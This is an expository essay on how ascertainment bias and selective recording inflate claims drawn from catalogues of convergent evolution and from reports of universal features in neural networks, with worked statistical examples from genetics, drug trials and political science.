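# Ascertainment bias in catalogues of convergent evolution and of universal features in neural networks

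## Convergence, universality and the argument from repetition to necessity

Convergent evolution is the independent evolution of a similar trait in separate lineages. The textbook example is the camera eye, in which a lens focuses an image onto a retina. Vertebrates and squid both have camera eyes, but their common ancestor probably had no complex eye, only light-sensitive cells. Some biologists call it parallel evolution when the lineages started out alike and then changed in the same way, but Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, find that distinction hard to draw and call every independently derived similarity convergent. They also give an example of a divergent outcome, in which lineages evolved different structures for the same task. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur, both live on grubs that they dig out of dead wood, the woodpecker with its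 beak and the aye-aye with its teeth and a long thin finger.

Researchers who study artificial neural networks call their counterpart to convergence "universality". A neural network is a program built from many simple units joined by numerical weights, and training adjusts the weights until the program does its task well. Nobody writes the resulting computation, so interpretability researchers have to work it out afterwards. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes it in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a weighted combination of units (a direction in the network's activity), responds to. A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

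The best-known example from Olah and colleagues is the curve detector, a unit in an image-recognition network that fires for a curved edge at one orientation. It receives input from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer, with positive weights arranged along the arc for detectors of the same orientation and negative weights for those facing the opposite way. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four vision networks with different designs.

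Many units respond to several different things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which makes it hard to say what would count as the same unit in another network. Researchers therefore often compare features learned by sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to represent a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

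Training also involves chance, since the weights usually start at random values. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and changing only the seed gives a replicate with the same design and data but a different starting point. Comparing separate runs is the field's closest equivalent to replaying history. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), for instance, tracks the neurons that recur across independently trained copies of the language model GPT-2.

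Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks learn the same features or circuits. The strong form holds that they learn the same specific ones, and the weak form only that they learn the same general kind. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the weak form as two models running the same algorithm but encoding it differently. Researchers still dispute particular cases. For example, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) contests a reported counterexample among small networks trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic).

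### The shared argument

Both fields use repetition to argue for something stronger than repetition. The argument runs:

1. Several separate systems faced the same task.
2. Each of them arrived at the same structure.
3. So the task requires that structure, and any other system that does the task well will have it too.

The third step is a claim of structural necessity. Stephen Jay Gould, the palaeontologist who did most to oppose this claim in biology, stated the inference clearly. In a passage quoted in *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution*, he wrote that if every rerun of the history of life came out much like the original, "what really happened pretty much had to occur". *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) applies the inference to machine learning. It argues that behaviour shared by many networks should depend mainly on what all those networks have in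 common, and that if this is the structure of their data, studying the networks may amount to studying the data. Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, made the point more loosely in the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He compared recurring circuits to the similar anatomies of animals and said that finding them tempts one to think "maybe it's actually something fundamental".

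The first two steps concern systems that somebody has examined, and the third concerns every system that could do the task. Gould's version bridges this gap because its premise is that *each* replay resembles the original. Several resemblances from an unknown number of replays would not have satisfied him. A single divergent case refutes necessity in the strict sense. The milder claim that most systems end up with the structure survives a few exceptions, but it is a claim about a proportion, which nobody can calculate from the successes alone.

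### Gould and Conway Morris

Gould made his case in *Wonderful Life* (1989), a book about the Burgess Shale, a deposit of animal fossils about half a billion years old. Many of the animals looked to him unlike anything alive today. He could see no trait that would have let an observer at the time pick out the survivors, and he concluded that "any replay of the tape" would lead evolution somewhere radically different. Blount and colleagues point out that Gould described the replay in two ways, first as a restart from identical conditions and later as a restart with some small early change. His remarks suggest that he mostly meant the second. In a later book, which *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* quotes, he called living things the fortuitous survivors of a much larger set "that could have functioned just as well". This is a claim about missing cases, since it implies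 that some workable designs never arose or died out by bad luck.

Simon Conway Morris, who had spent decades on the same Cambrian animals, drew nearly the opposite lesson. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that convergence turns up at every level from molecules to social systems, that evolution has "surprisingly few choices", and that something very like a human is "an evolutionary inevitability". By his count, flight evolved at least twice and perhaps four times among the theropod dinosaurs, the group that includes birds. Some bacteria build many-sided protein compartments that closely resemble the coats of viruses, and certain single-celled plankton have a camera eye.

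Conway Morris's response to a laboratory result shows how much the conclusion depends on which cases are counted. Richard Lenski's group has kept 12 initially identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving under identical conditions, and after more than 65,000 generations only one had evolved the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen. Conway Morris, writing when the experiment was younger, accepted that the change had depended on lucky mutations. But he replied that most other microbes can use citrate, and that *E. coli* in the wild can do so with the help of plasmids, small pieces of DNA that pass between bacteria. He therefore called the contingency "genuine, but of only parochial relevance". Both counts, one population in 12 and the great majority of microbes, are fair, but they use different reference classes, the sets of cases that people agree to treat as trials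 of the claim.

The two men also differed more in tone than in substance. Gould granted that physical law constrains the general form of organisms and said the question was one of scale. In *Contingency and Convergence*, a review of an earlier book by Conway Morris, Foote (1998) attributed the quarrel partly to a confusion between details and broad properties. A replay of evolution might well produce predators on the sea floor without producing *Conus*, a genus of snails that stun their prey with toxins. Biologists now mostly ask when evolution repeats itself. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence*, a study of gene expression in fishes from extreme environments, takes this approach.

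### When a convergence counts as an experiment

Convergence is evidence against Gould's thesis only if it works like a repeated experiment. Powell and Mariscal (2015) set out the conditions for this in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*. In a natural experiment, researchers choose cases that already differ in some respects and match in others, and this choice replaces laboratory controls. To test Gould's thesis, the cases must at least be independent in their developmental machinery, the inherited genes and processes that build a body.

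*Anolis* lizards fail this test, although several authors have cited them against Gould. They have repeatedly evolved the same set of forms on separate Caribbean islands, each form suited to a particular microhabitat. But the lizards on every island started with much the same way of building a body, which may explain the repetition. Gould expected this sort of repetition. Powell and Mariscal use "Gouldian repetition" for cases where selection keeps acting on inherited machinery that could easily have been otherwise, and they reserve "true convergence" for other cases of repeated evolution.

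They then grade convergences in three respects. Specificity is the amount of detail the repeated traits share, so blubber is more specific than insulation. Independence is higher when the cases rely less on common developmental machinery. Scope depends on how widespread the necessary conditions are. The drag of water affects anything that swims, whereas flowers can adapt to beetles only where there are beetles. A convergence that scores high on all three is the strongest evidence against Gould.

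Powell and Mariscal object that the existing collections lump all cases together, which they call the "lumping problem". They write that "the sheer number of iterations, without further analysis, tells us very little". Flowers specialised for beetle pollination have evolved more than 20 times, and mimicry of ants more than 70 times among insects and spiders. But if ants themselves are an accident of this planet's history, the repeated evolution of ant mimicry gives no reason to expect it in a replay of evolution. Vessels for transporting water have evolved far less often than beetle-pollinated flowers, but Powell and Mariscal rate them as better evidence because the physics of water transport is the same everywhere.

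Image-forming eyes rate well under this scheme because their structure is detailed, they occur in very distantly related groups, and light is nearly everywhere. However, a shared gene, *Pax-6*, triggers eye development in both vertebrates and arthropods, which looks like common inheritance. Powell and Mariscal answer that *Pax-6* starts eye development but does not determine the arrangement of parts that makes two eyes alike. They still call the case strong but not decisive.

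The same worries apply to networks. Replicates that differ only in their seed share a design, a dataset and a training procedure, much as the lizards share a body plan, and a structure could recur among them because of any of these. Agreement between AlexNet and a residual network is better evidence, and it is stronger still if, as Olah and colleagues report, some of the same features appear after training on a different image collection. Lumping also has a counterpart in network research. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) observes that studies for and against universality differ drastically in scope and in what they treat as equivalent. *What, Where, and How* (2026), which compares two models of computer code on two languages, finds that the same concepts get a circuit in both models, but that the models differ in where the processing happens and how it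 builds up over the layers, a difference that a yes-or-no answer about whether circuits are universal would hide.

### Ascertainment bias

Even if this sorting left only independent, detailed and comparable convergences on a list, there would still be a problem with how cases got onto it. Geneticists encountered this problem more than a century ago.

When both parents are healthy carriers of a recessive disease, each child has a one-in-four chance of being affected. *The genetic basis of music ability* gives this ratio for recessive inheritance and warns that the way researchers find families may inflate it. Among sixteen such couples with two children each, we would expect nine families with no affected child, six with one and one with two. That makes 8 affected children out of 32, or a quarter. But a doctor who finds families through their sick children will see only the seven families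 with an affected child, and will count 8 affected children out of 14, or 57 per cent.

Every diagnosis in that survey is correct, but the estimate is wrong because a family's chance of being included depended on how its children turned out. Ascertainment bias is this kind of distortion, in which the chance of recording a case depends on its outcome.

Wilhelm Weinberg, a general practitioner and obstetrician in Stuttgart, published ways of correcting for it in 1912. One of them, described in Curt Stern's biographical entry *Weinberg, Wilhelm*, is to count only the siblings of affected children. In the example above, the six families with one affected child contribute six healthy siblings. The family with two contributes two affected siblings, since each child is the other's sibling, so two of the eight siblings are affected, which is again a quarter. The correction is possible because the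 doctor knows the inclusion probability, the chance that a case of a given kind enters the data. Here it is zero for a family with no affected child and, if the doctor misses nobody, one for every other family.

Like the nine healthy families, the aye-aye is missing from a list of convergences. It faced the same task as the woodpecker but solved it differently, so someone compiling similarities has nothing to record. Powell and Mariscal recognize this difficulty but are not troubled by it. They note that the vast majority of roughly 70 lineages with eyespots never evolved an eye with a distinct lens. But they argue that Gould's thesis concerns outcomes that would hardly ever recur in thousands of replays of evolution, so even a handful of true convergences "in a sea of non-convergence" counts heavily against a strong version of it.

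This is a fair answer to Gould, but it does not support the case for structural necessity. If most lineages that could have evolved a lens did without one, then evolution can produce lenses repeatedly but does not have to. Powell and Mariscal also urge caution because it is unclear how similar the conditions must be before a lineage counts as a failure to converge, and this objection is harder to answer. An animal that only needs to tell light from shade arguably never needed to form an image, so its lack of a lens may not be such a failure.

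Foote had already asked for more than "the mere tabulation of cases". He proposed comparing the length of time during which conditions favoured a property with the length of time the property actually existed, weighted for the number of lineages that had the opportunity to evolve it. A long delay before the property appeared would point to contingency. Foote asked why whales took so long to appear if large, fast filter-feeders are as inevitable as Conway Morris supposed. He did not address how to decide when conditions are favourable, which is most of the task. But his ratio, unlike the lists, has a denominator, the full number of eligible cases, convergent or not, against which to count the recorded convergences.

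Interpretability researchers also lack a denominator, though they have part of one for curve detectors. Olah and colleagues report these in every non-trivial vision model they had carefully examined, but could not say how many other features behave like that. They called their evidence "anecdotal" and left open whether the few low-level features they had seen recur were "the exception or the rule". Ant mimicry has evolved more than 70 times, and a couple of visual features recur from network to network, but in both cases the total number of candidates is unknown.

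## How selective recording distorts an estimate

Suppose 1,000 lineages, or 1,000 networks, face the same task, and 200 of them solve it with the structure of interest while 800 use something else. The true rate of convergence is 20 per cent. If researchers notice and write up half of the convergent cases but only 2 per cent of the divergent ones, their list will have 100 convergent entries and 16 divergent ones. A reader who takes the list at face value will think that about 86 per cent of cases converge.

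The error has a simple form when we write it in odds, the number of convergent cases for each divergent one. Let a share *p* of *N* cases converge, and let the inclusion probability be *a* for a convergent case and *b* for a divergent one. On average the list will have *N* × *p* × *a* convergent entries and *N* × (1 − *p*) × *b* divergent ones. Dividing one by the other removes *N*:

recorded odds = true odds × (*a* ÷ *b*)

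In the example the true odds are 0.25, or 20 per cent, and *a* ÷ *b* is 25, so the recorded odds are 6.25, or 86 per cent. Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters. Recording one case in a thousand regardless of outcome gives the right answer on average, but recording every convergence and only half of the divergent cases doubles the odds. Because *N* has dropped out, collecting more cases in the same way doesn't reduce the bias. With 10,000 cases the list grows to 1,000 convergent and 160 divergent entries, which narrows the margin of error but leaves the estimate at 86 per cent.

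Measuring the ratio requires a record of unpublished cases, which is rare but exists for drug trials. Companies must register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use to get a drug approved, so the agency's files include the failures. In *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018) used those files to follow 105 antidepressant trials, of which the FDA had judged 53 positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials (98 per cent) but only 25 of the negative or questionable ones (48 per cent). The ratio is therefore about 2, and a success rate of 50 per cent across all the trials rises to 68 per cent among the published ones.

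The formula covers only missing cases, but articles also reported ten of the 25 published negative trials as positive, either by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or by replacing the main outcome with a better one. This raises the apparent success rate to 81 per cent. A similar error would occur if a researcher described a divergent circuit so loosely that it passed for another instance of a known one.

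The ratio also changes over time. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) found that the share of negative trials with a published report matching the FDA's verdict rose from 11 per cent for older antidepressants to 47 per cent for newer ones. A correction calculated for the older drugs would have been badly wrong for the newer ones.

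For convergent evolution, the direction of the bias is clearer than its size. Speed and Arbuckle (2016), in *Quantification provides a conceptual basis for convergent evolution*, describe the literature as "strongly biased towards reporting demonstrations of convergence". This description puts the ratio above 1 but does not quantify it.

### Lists that admit only convergences

In a catalogue of convergences, *b* is zero, so the recorded odds are infinite whatever the true odds are. A second defect of such a catalogue appears in the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under a rival hypothesis.

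Under one hypothesis, 95 per cent of eligible cases converge, and under another, 20 per cent do. Drawing a convergent case at random is 4.75 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, and ten independent draws with the same result favour the first by almost six million to one. Ten random entries from a catalogue of convergences would all be convergent under either hypothesis, because the compiler included only convergent cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1 for each entry and for all ten together.

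The number of entries can still carry information, but only when someone sets it against the number of opportunities. A catalogue that captures half of all convergences would reach 100 entries if 200 lineages had the opportunity and all of them converged. It would also reach 100 if 1,000 had the opportunity and 20 per cent converged, or 5,000 and 4 per cent. Speed and Arbuckle make a related point about comparing groups of organisms. A group with more species, or an older one, has had more chances to converge, so they suggest dividing the count by the number of species or by elapsed time. (Traits that evolve at random will also produce some convergences by chance.)

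Machine-learning researchers call this problem learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which usually list the diseases that doctors have found in a patient but not the ones the patient doesn't have. The share of patients diagnosed with a disease is the share who have it multiplied by the share of those cases that doctors find, and the records show only the result. If 10 per cent of patients have a diagnosis of diabetes, that could mean that 10 per cent are diabetic and doctors missed nobody, or that half are diabetic and doctors found one in five.

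To separate them, researchers have to add an assumption. According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), the usual assumptions all attribute as many of the missing labels as possible to incomplete labelling. In evolution, this would mean counting as many unlisted lineages as possible as unreported convergences, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The compiler of a catalogue also often doesn't know how many cases could have been listed, whereas the hospital knows how many patients it has.

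The positive cases on such a list may also be unrepresentative. Bekker and Davis describe a common pattern in which positives that look most like negatives are least likely to be labelled, as when doctors miss a disease with few symptoms. If biologists and interpretability researchers likewise overlook weaker resemblances, their lists will make convergent structures seem more alike than they usually are.

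### Selecting cases by their outcome

Political scientists had the same argument about case studies. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, examined the claim that repressing labour helps a poor country to grow. Scholars had based it mostly on Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, which had all grown fast while their governments controlled unions. Geddes objected that this was only half the necessary information, because nobody had checked whether slow-growing countries also repressed labour.

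Geddes scored developing countries from 1 (free unions and legal strikes) to 4 (unions illegal or wholly under government control) and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. The relationship disappeared in the broad sample, where the slope was slightly negative and repression accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in growth, compared with 56 per cent among East Asian countries alone. East Asian economies had grown by an average of 5.2 per cent a year and African ones by 1.0 per cent, so choosing countries by region came close to choosing them by growth. Geddes argued that the original cases could not have supported the theory, but she did not claim to have refuted it, since it might survive a test with proper controls.

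A claim of structural necessity covers only systems that do the task well, so selecting cases by success does not bias a test of it, but selecting them by structure does. For example, a researcher can fairly test whether image recognition requires curve detectors by collecting networks that recognise images well and looking for curve detectors in each one. The test would be biased if the researcher collected only networks in which somebody had already reported curve detectors.

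Geddes's objection applies in full to the further claim that the task explains the structure. Anyone who makes that claim should also look at systems that never faced the task, because if those systems have the structure just as often, something else must explain it. People may still disagree about which systems to compare. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, finds that debates among political scientists sometimes stalled over the right frame of comparison, which is the reference class problem again.

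### Worst-case bounds

Even when the inclusion probabilities are unknown, the data limit what the true share of convergent cases can be. Suppose that 500 cases are eligible and that the literature contains 90 convergent and 10 divergent ones. The recorded cases give an estimate of 90 per cent, but 400 cases are missing. The true share could be anywhere from 18 per cent (90 out of 500), if all the missing cases diverged, to 98 per cent (490 out of 500), if they all converged.

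The economist Charles Manski developed this kind of analysis. Manski (2026) explains in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that the width of the range equals the share of cases that are missing, here 80 percentage points, and that a larger sample with the same share missing would not narrow it. He distinguishes this uncertainty, which calls for better data, from sampling error, which more data reduces. The single figure of 90 per cent depends on the assumption that cases go missing regardless of their outcome. Manski thinks this assumption is rarely credible for data gathered by passive observation, and it seems clearly to fail for a literature that favours convergence.

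Weaker assumptions narrow the range by less but are easier to defend. If convergent cases are at least as likely to be published as divergent ones, then by the odds formula the true share is no higher than the recorded one, and the range becomes 18 to 90 per cent. If we also assume they are at most five times as likely to be published, the true odds are at least 9 ÷ 5, and the range becomes 64 to 90 per cent. If the limit is 25 times, the lower end drops to 26 per cent. Manski also narrows a range by combining groups. In his example, the data allow survival rates of 40 to 70, 20 to 60 and 50 to 100 per cent for the patients of three clinicians. If all the patients have the same chance of survival, it must be between 50 and 60 per cent, where the three ranges overlap. Biologists could combine several groups of species in the same way, but they would have to argue that the groups share one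 rate of convergence, which seems hard to justify.

The statistician William Cochran, who had helped to propose a worst-case analysis of surveys in 1954, later judged such bounds too wide to be useful. Manski thinks researchers who get a wide range should accept that they can't conclude as much as they had hoped. Calculating the range here also requires knowing that 500 cases were eligible. If that number is unknown, the lower bound falls towards zero.

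### Traits that count only when they recur

Even an accurate and complete list of convergent traits can mislead, because convergence requires at least two lineages and the list therefore excludes every trait that evolved only once.

If each of ten independent lineages has a probability of 0.10 of evolving each of 1,000 possible traits, then on average 349 traits will evolve in no lineage, 387 in exactly one and 264 in two or more. A catalogue of convergent evolution lists only the last 264, which have 613 occurrences among them, or 2.32 lineages each. A biologist who divides 2.32 by ten will estimate the rate at 0.23, more than twice the true rate. The estimate can't fall below 0.20, because every listed trait occurs in at least two of the ten lineages, so a true rate of 0.01 would still give an estimate of about 0.20.

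Selective recording puts the same floor under estimates in genetics. In *The effect of ascertainment on penetrance estimates for rare variants*, Paterson, Seok and Vieland (2023) simulated studies of penetrance, the chance that someone who carries a genetic variant will develop the disease. The simulated families had two children and entered a study only if at least one child was an affected carrier. When the true penetrance was 50 per cent, a plain count gave 88 per cent on average under the usual model of recruitment. When it was 5 per cent, a plain count gave more than 70 per cent. The equivalent for neural networks is a feature that researchers start to track only after seeing it in a second model.

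### Corrections and what they assume

One remedy is conditional likelihood, which divides the probability of each observation by the probability that it would have been recorded. With a true rate of 0.10, the chance that exactly two of the ten lineages have a trait is 0.194, and the chance that at least two have it is 0.264, so 73 per cent of the traits on the list should occur in exactly two lineages. The analyst works out these proportions for every possible rate and picks the rate that fits the list best. If the listed traits occur in an average of 2.32 lineages each, the best-fitting rate is 0.10, which matches the true rate.

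Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees from anatomy use the same kind of correction. They score species on characters such as whether two bones of the skull touch. A character that is identical in every species seldom gets into the table, because anatomists notice characters that vary. *Bayesian Analysis Using a Simple Likelihood Model Outperforms Parsimony* points out that a table of only varying characters makes evolution look faster than it was. The standard correction divides the likelihood of each character by the probability that a character varies. It doesn't require knowing how many constant characters went unrecorded, a number that there is no agreed way to determine.

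Sometimes the filter removes too much for any correction to work. Allman, Holder and Rhodes (2009), in *Estimating Trees from Filtered Data*, studied tables that keep a character only if it has at least two states and each state occurs in at least two species. Four species can be related by three different trees, ignoring the position of the root. Allman and colleagues proved that each tree can produce every possible mix of recorded characters, so no method could identify the right one even from an infinite table. With eight or more species, the tree can be recovered. They also warn that an analysis that ignores the filter can favour a wrong tree more and more strongly as characters accumulate.

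A catalogue that records only whether each case converged poses the same problem as the four species. If a share *p* of cases converge and only those can enter, the conditional probability of each entry is *p* ÷ *p*. This equals 1 for every *p*, so the entries cannot be used to estimate *p*. The correction worked for the ten lineages only because the list recorded the number of lineages for each trait, and that number varied.

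Analysts who use conditional likelihood must know the rule that decided which traits entered the list. Suppose that biologists noticed a trait only when at least three lineages had it, but an analyst corrected for a threshold of two. The corrected estimate would be 0.27, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate from a list with the lower threshold. Paterson and colleagues found errors of this kind with a standard genetic correction. When the true penetrance was 50 per cent, it gave average estimates between 38 and 60 per cent, depending on how strongly recruiters had favoured families with several affected members. Yet researchers seldom write their rules down. Allman and colleagues cite a survey in which fewer than 20 per cent of papers on anatomical characters reported how researchers decided what to exclude.

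The worked example also assumes that lineages are independent and that all traits have the same rate. It needs a long list because rates of 0.01 and 0.10 predict averages of 2.03 and 2.32 lineages per trait, a difference that would be easy to miss in a short list.

Survey statisticians more often use inverse-probability weighting. They weight each recorded case by one divided by its inclusion probability, so that it also represents similar cases that nobody recorded. In the example at the start of this section, each convergent entry counts as 2 and each divergent entry as 50. The 100 convergent and 16 divergent entries become 200 and 800, and the estimate returns to 20 per cent.

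The estimate depends heavily on the small probability that a divergent case is published. If an analyst assumes 4 per cent instead of 2, the 16 entries represent only 400 cases and the estimate rises to 33 per cent. At 1 per cent, it falls to 11 per cent. In a designed survey, the statistician sets the probabilities before drawing the sample. For other samples they are unknown, and *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) treats estimating them as one of the most crucial steps in the analysis.

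Selective recording is a particularly hard problem for lists of convergences, because the chance of inclusion depends on the outcome being estimated. Statisticians call such inclusion "nonignorable". *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) handles it by assuming a particular mathematical form for the dependence and using a separate reference survey with a known design. Biologists and interpretability researchers would have to build a similar reference sample before they could use this method.

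Weighting also requires that every kind of case had some chance of entering the catalogue. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) calls this condition an idealization even for ordinary surveys, since most include a few people who will effectively never respond. Likewise, no divergent case can enter a catalogue of convergences, so the weighted estimate of the convergence rate is 100 per cent, whatever the true rate.

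### What a list can and cannot establish

One well-confirmed entry in a list of convergences is enough to prove that a structure can do a given task, and two independent entries prove that it arose more than once. So Powell and Mariscal could use a few convergences against Gould's strongest claims.

A long list of convergent cases doesn't show that a structure is usual. Suppose a literature that would have accepted divergent cases contains 100 independent convergences and no exceptions. If both kinds of case were equally likely to enter, we could say with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 3 per cent of all cases diverge. If convergent cases were 25 times as likely to enter, as in the first example, that upper limit would rise to 43 per cent.

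Showing that a design is necessary is harder still, because even a complete census would leave out alternatives that no lineage or training run has produced. Ruling those out requires an argument from physics or mathematics about which designs can do the task at all.

A single divergent case still refutes a claim of necessity, however it was found, provided that the system faced the same task, did it about as well and used a different structure. In the example of 500 cases, the ten divergent ones keep the upper bound below 100 per cent even if every missing case converged. The aye-aye refutes the claim that getting grubs out of wood requires a beak, but not the claim that it requires some hard tool for opening the wood, since the aye-aye uses its teeth. A hundred more such animals, if collected because they were exceptions, would be no better for estimating how common exceptions are than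 the catalogues are for estimating how common convergence is.

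## Catalogues of convergent evolution and what they leave out

Conway Morris produced two of the main catalogues of convergence. In his book *Life's Solution: Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* (2003), he used a long series of examples to argue that biologists had underestimated the extent and importance of convergence. Around 2011, his group at Cambridge launched the Map of Life, a website that its manager described to the university science magazine BlueSci (2011) as a "gigantic, interconnected encyclopedia" of examples. According to the Node's *Map of Life* (2011), it has hundreds of articles, on subjects such as camera eyes in jellyfish and snails. The University of Cambridge highlighted an entry on Australia's thorny devil and North America's desert horned lizard, which collect drinking water through their skin in the same way after 150 million years of separate evolution.

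George McGhee's *Convergent Evolution: Limited Forms Most Beautiful* (2011) is more orderly. According to *On the Limits of Diversity*, a review by Klimentidis (2012), the book covers examples from locomotion and prey capture to organ systems, and gives each one a table of the lineages that converged on the trait. The tables leave out lineages that faced the same problem and evolved differently, so they can't show how often convergence happens.

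There are also public lists, such as Connie Barlow's *Let There Be Sight!* (2003, revised until 2015), which has about 90 entries. Barlow took roughly a fifth of them from Conway Morris and found the rest by reading scientific journals for years "with an eye to detect examples of evolutionary convergence". She groups them under headings such as plant forms, biochemicals and return to the water, and asks readers to send her more examples.

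Barlow subtitled her list "A Celebration of Convergent Evolution", so readers shouldn't expect it to include cases where evolution did not converge. This omission becomes a problem when people use collections like these to estimate how common convergence is. *A smartphone analogy to explore the origin of animals*, a paper from January 2026, states that the same innovations very often occur independently, "suggesting that convergent evolution is a dominant process", and cites Conway Morris among others in support.

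### How a resemblance becomes an entry

An entry usually begins when somebody notices that two distantly related organisms look or behave alike. Losos and Ricklefs (2009), in a review of evolution on islands, say that a favourite pastime of evolutionary biologists is finding a continental counterpart for each species in an island group. They point out that the biologist can search anywhere in the world, and that some island species have no counterpart. With so many candidates, finding a match for one species is much easier than matching the animals of one island to those of one other place.

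The next step is to show that the resemblance evolved independently, which requires a reliable evolutionary tree. Losos (2017), in an excerpt from his book *Improbable Destinies*, gives the example of caffeine. In 2014 researchers used DNA to show that cacao is more closely related to maple and eucalyptus trees than to coffee or tea. Caffeine therefore most likely evolved separately in coffee, tea and cacao. The study concentrated on these three plants, although kola nuts and guarana seeds also contain caffeine, so the count of three origins partly reflects the team's choice of plants.

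Sometimes convergent species look so alike that biologists mistake them for one species and miss the convergence. Until 2013, zoologists thought that the beaked sea snake was a single species living from the Arabian Gulf to Australia. A routine genetic comparison then showed that the Australian snakes are more closely related to other Australian sea snakes than to the Asian ones. The beak, the colouring and the aggression had all evolved twice. Poorly studied groups must contain other such cases, which no catalogue can include yet.

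Catalogues of convergent evolution are less likely to include divergent cases. Sabre teeth evolved at least three times in the Carnivora (the order that includes cats and dogs) and once each in the creodonts, an extinct group of mammals, and the South American marsupials. Blount and colleagues ask how many other predators lived in the same conditions without evolving sabre teeth, and remark that we rarely know. Biologists identify convergence after the fact, by starting with a trait such as sabre teeth and looking for other lineages that have it. To record the predators that didn't evolve sabre teeth, they would have to start with the conditions, work out which predators lived in them, and check each one's teeth.

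Barlow's list includes a few failures to converge, but only as details in entries about successes. Barlow presents Old World and New World vultures as convergent, but notes that only the Old World vultures can grasp flesh with their toes. She writes that kangaroo-like hopping rodents have "not yet" evolved in the deserts of South America, and adds a biologist's prediction that one day they will. It is also hard to tell what counts as one instance of convergence. Barlow's entry on mole-like animals gives 3 orders, 11 families and 150 genera, but not the number of separate origins.

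Geneticists looking for the mutations behind a convergent trait often find the same gene in species after species, which suggests that evolution has few ways to produce the trait. Losos (2011), in *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint*, warns that ascertainment and publication bias could also create this pattern, and gives dark colouring and the gene *Mc1r* as a prime example. Once a gene is known for making animals dark, researchers presumably check it first in the next dark animal, and a positive result is easier to publish than a negative one.

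### What the critics ask for

Speed and Arbuckle describe the literature as biased towards demonstrations of convergence, and they call McGhee's book excellent but "example-driven". They want biologists to measure how often convergence happens and how strong it is. One of the oldest tools for this is the consistency index, which biologists devised to check evolutionary trees. It divides the smallest number of changes that could explain a trait's distribution by the number that the tree requires. A trait with two states needs at least one change, so if the tree requires four, the index is 0.25. If the trait evolved once and was never lost, the index is 1.

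The index has an advantage over a catalogue because researchers can calculate it for every trait in a dataset, including those that never converged. But the results are biased, as Speed and Arbuckle explain. Biologists have often built trees by choosing the one that needs the fewest changes. That tree also has the least convergence, so an index calculated from it will tend to understate how much occurred. The index also falls as researchers add species. And it counts how many times a trait evolved, but not how many lineages had a reason to evolve it, which researchers need to know to test a claim of necessity.

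A second criticism is that catalogues do not account for chance. Stayton (2015), in *What does convergent evolution mean?*, argues that long lists do not show convergence to be ubiquitous without comparison to a null model, a calculation of how much would occur if nothing favoured it. Suppose that 20 lineages evolve at random among 50 equally likely body forms. Each of the 190 pairs of lineages has a 1 in 50 chance of matching, so we should expect about four matches, and the chance of at least one is about 99 per cent. With 200 lineages there are 19,900 pairs and about 400 matches. A catalogue of these matches would be long even though no form had any advantage over another.

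Stayton blames part of the confusion on definitions. Some biologists use "convergence" to mean only that two lineages have become alike, while others also require a particular cause, such as adaptation to the same conditions. Anyone who switches between the two definitions may find a resemblance and assume its cause. Conway Morris invites this mistake in *Life's Solution* by defining convergence as a "recurrent tendency" to find the same solution to a need. Under that definition, each new catalogue entry seems to be evidence of a tendency, even though the biologist has observed only a likeness.

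Species can evolve the same trait without sharing a need for it. Losos reports that many salamander species have gone from five toes to four, and that the number of toes depends partly on how many cells are in the limb bud. A salamander that evolves a smaller body or larger cells has fewer cells in the bud and may lose a toe as a side effect. Chance and side effects are plausible explanations for a missing toe, but much less so for an eye with a lens, a retina and an iris. This criticism is therefore a reason to remove the simplest entries from a catalogue, but not the elaborate ones.

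Russell Powell raised an early form of the lumping problem against Conway Morris before writing about it with Mariscal. He accepted that Conway Morris has good examples of convergence caused by outside conditions, especially among the senses, but objected that Conway Morris gives no principled way of weighing them against the rest. His less familiar objection is to Conway Morris's view that the recurring forms are stable points to which evolution is drawn. If they are, lineages that reach them should survive longer or split into more species than lineages that don't, and Powell finds no evidence in the book that they do.

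### The woodpecker's job without woodpeckers

Woodpeckers chisel into wood with a stout bill and pull out grubs with a long, extensible tongue. They are poor at colonising distant places, so many islands have none. Losos and Ricklefs describe four island species that also feed by extracting grubs from wood.

On Madagascar, the aye-aye probes holes in wood with its elongated finger. In the Galápagos, the woodpecker finch holds a cactus spine in its beak and pokes it into holes. In New Zealand, the sexes of the extinct huia had different bills. The male chiselled into wood with a short bill, while the female used a longer, narrower, curved one to reach into crevices that the male could not get at. The Hawaiian akiapolaau digs with the short lower half of its beak and extracts the insect with the long, curved upper half.

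Whether these four species converged depends on how closely we describe what they do.

| Description of the solution | Island species that fit it |
|---|---|
| Gets grubs out of wood | All four |
| Reaches them with something long and thin | All four |
| Reaches them with part of its own body | Aye-aye, huia, akiapolaau |
| Reaches them with its bill | Huia, akiapolaau |
| Reaches them with a long tongue, like a woodpecker | None |

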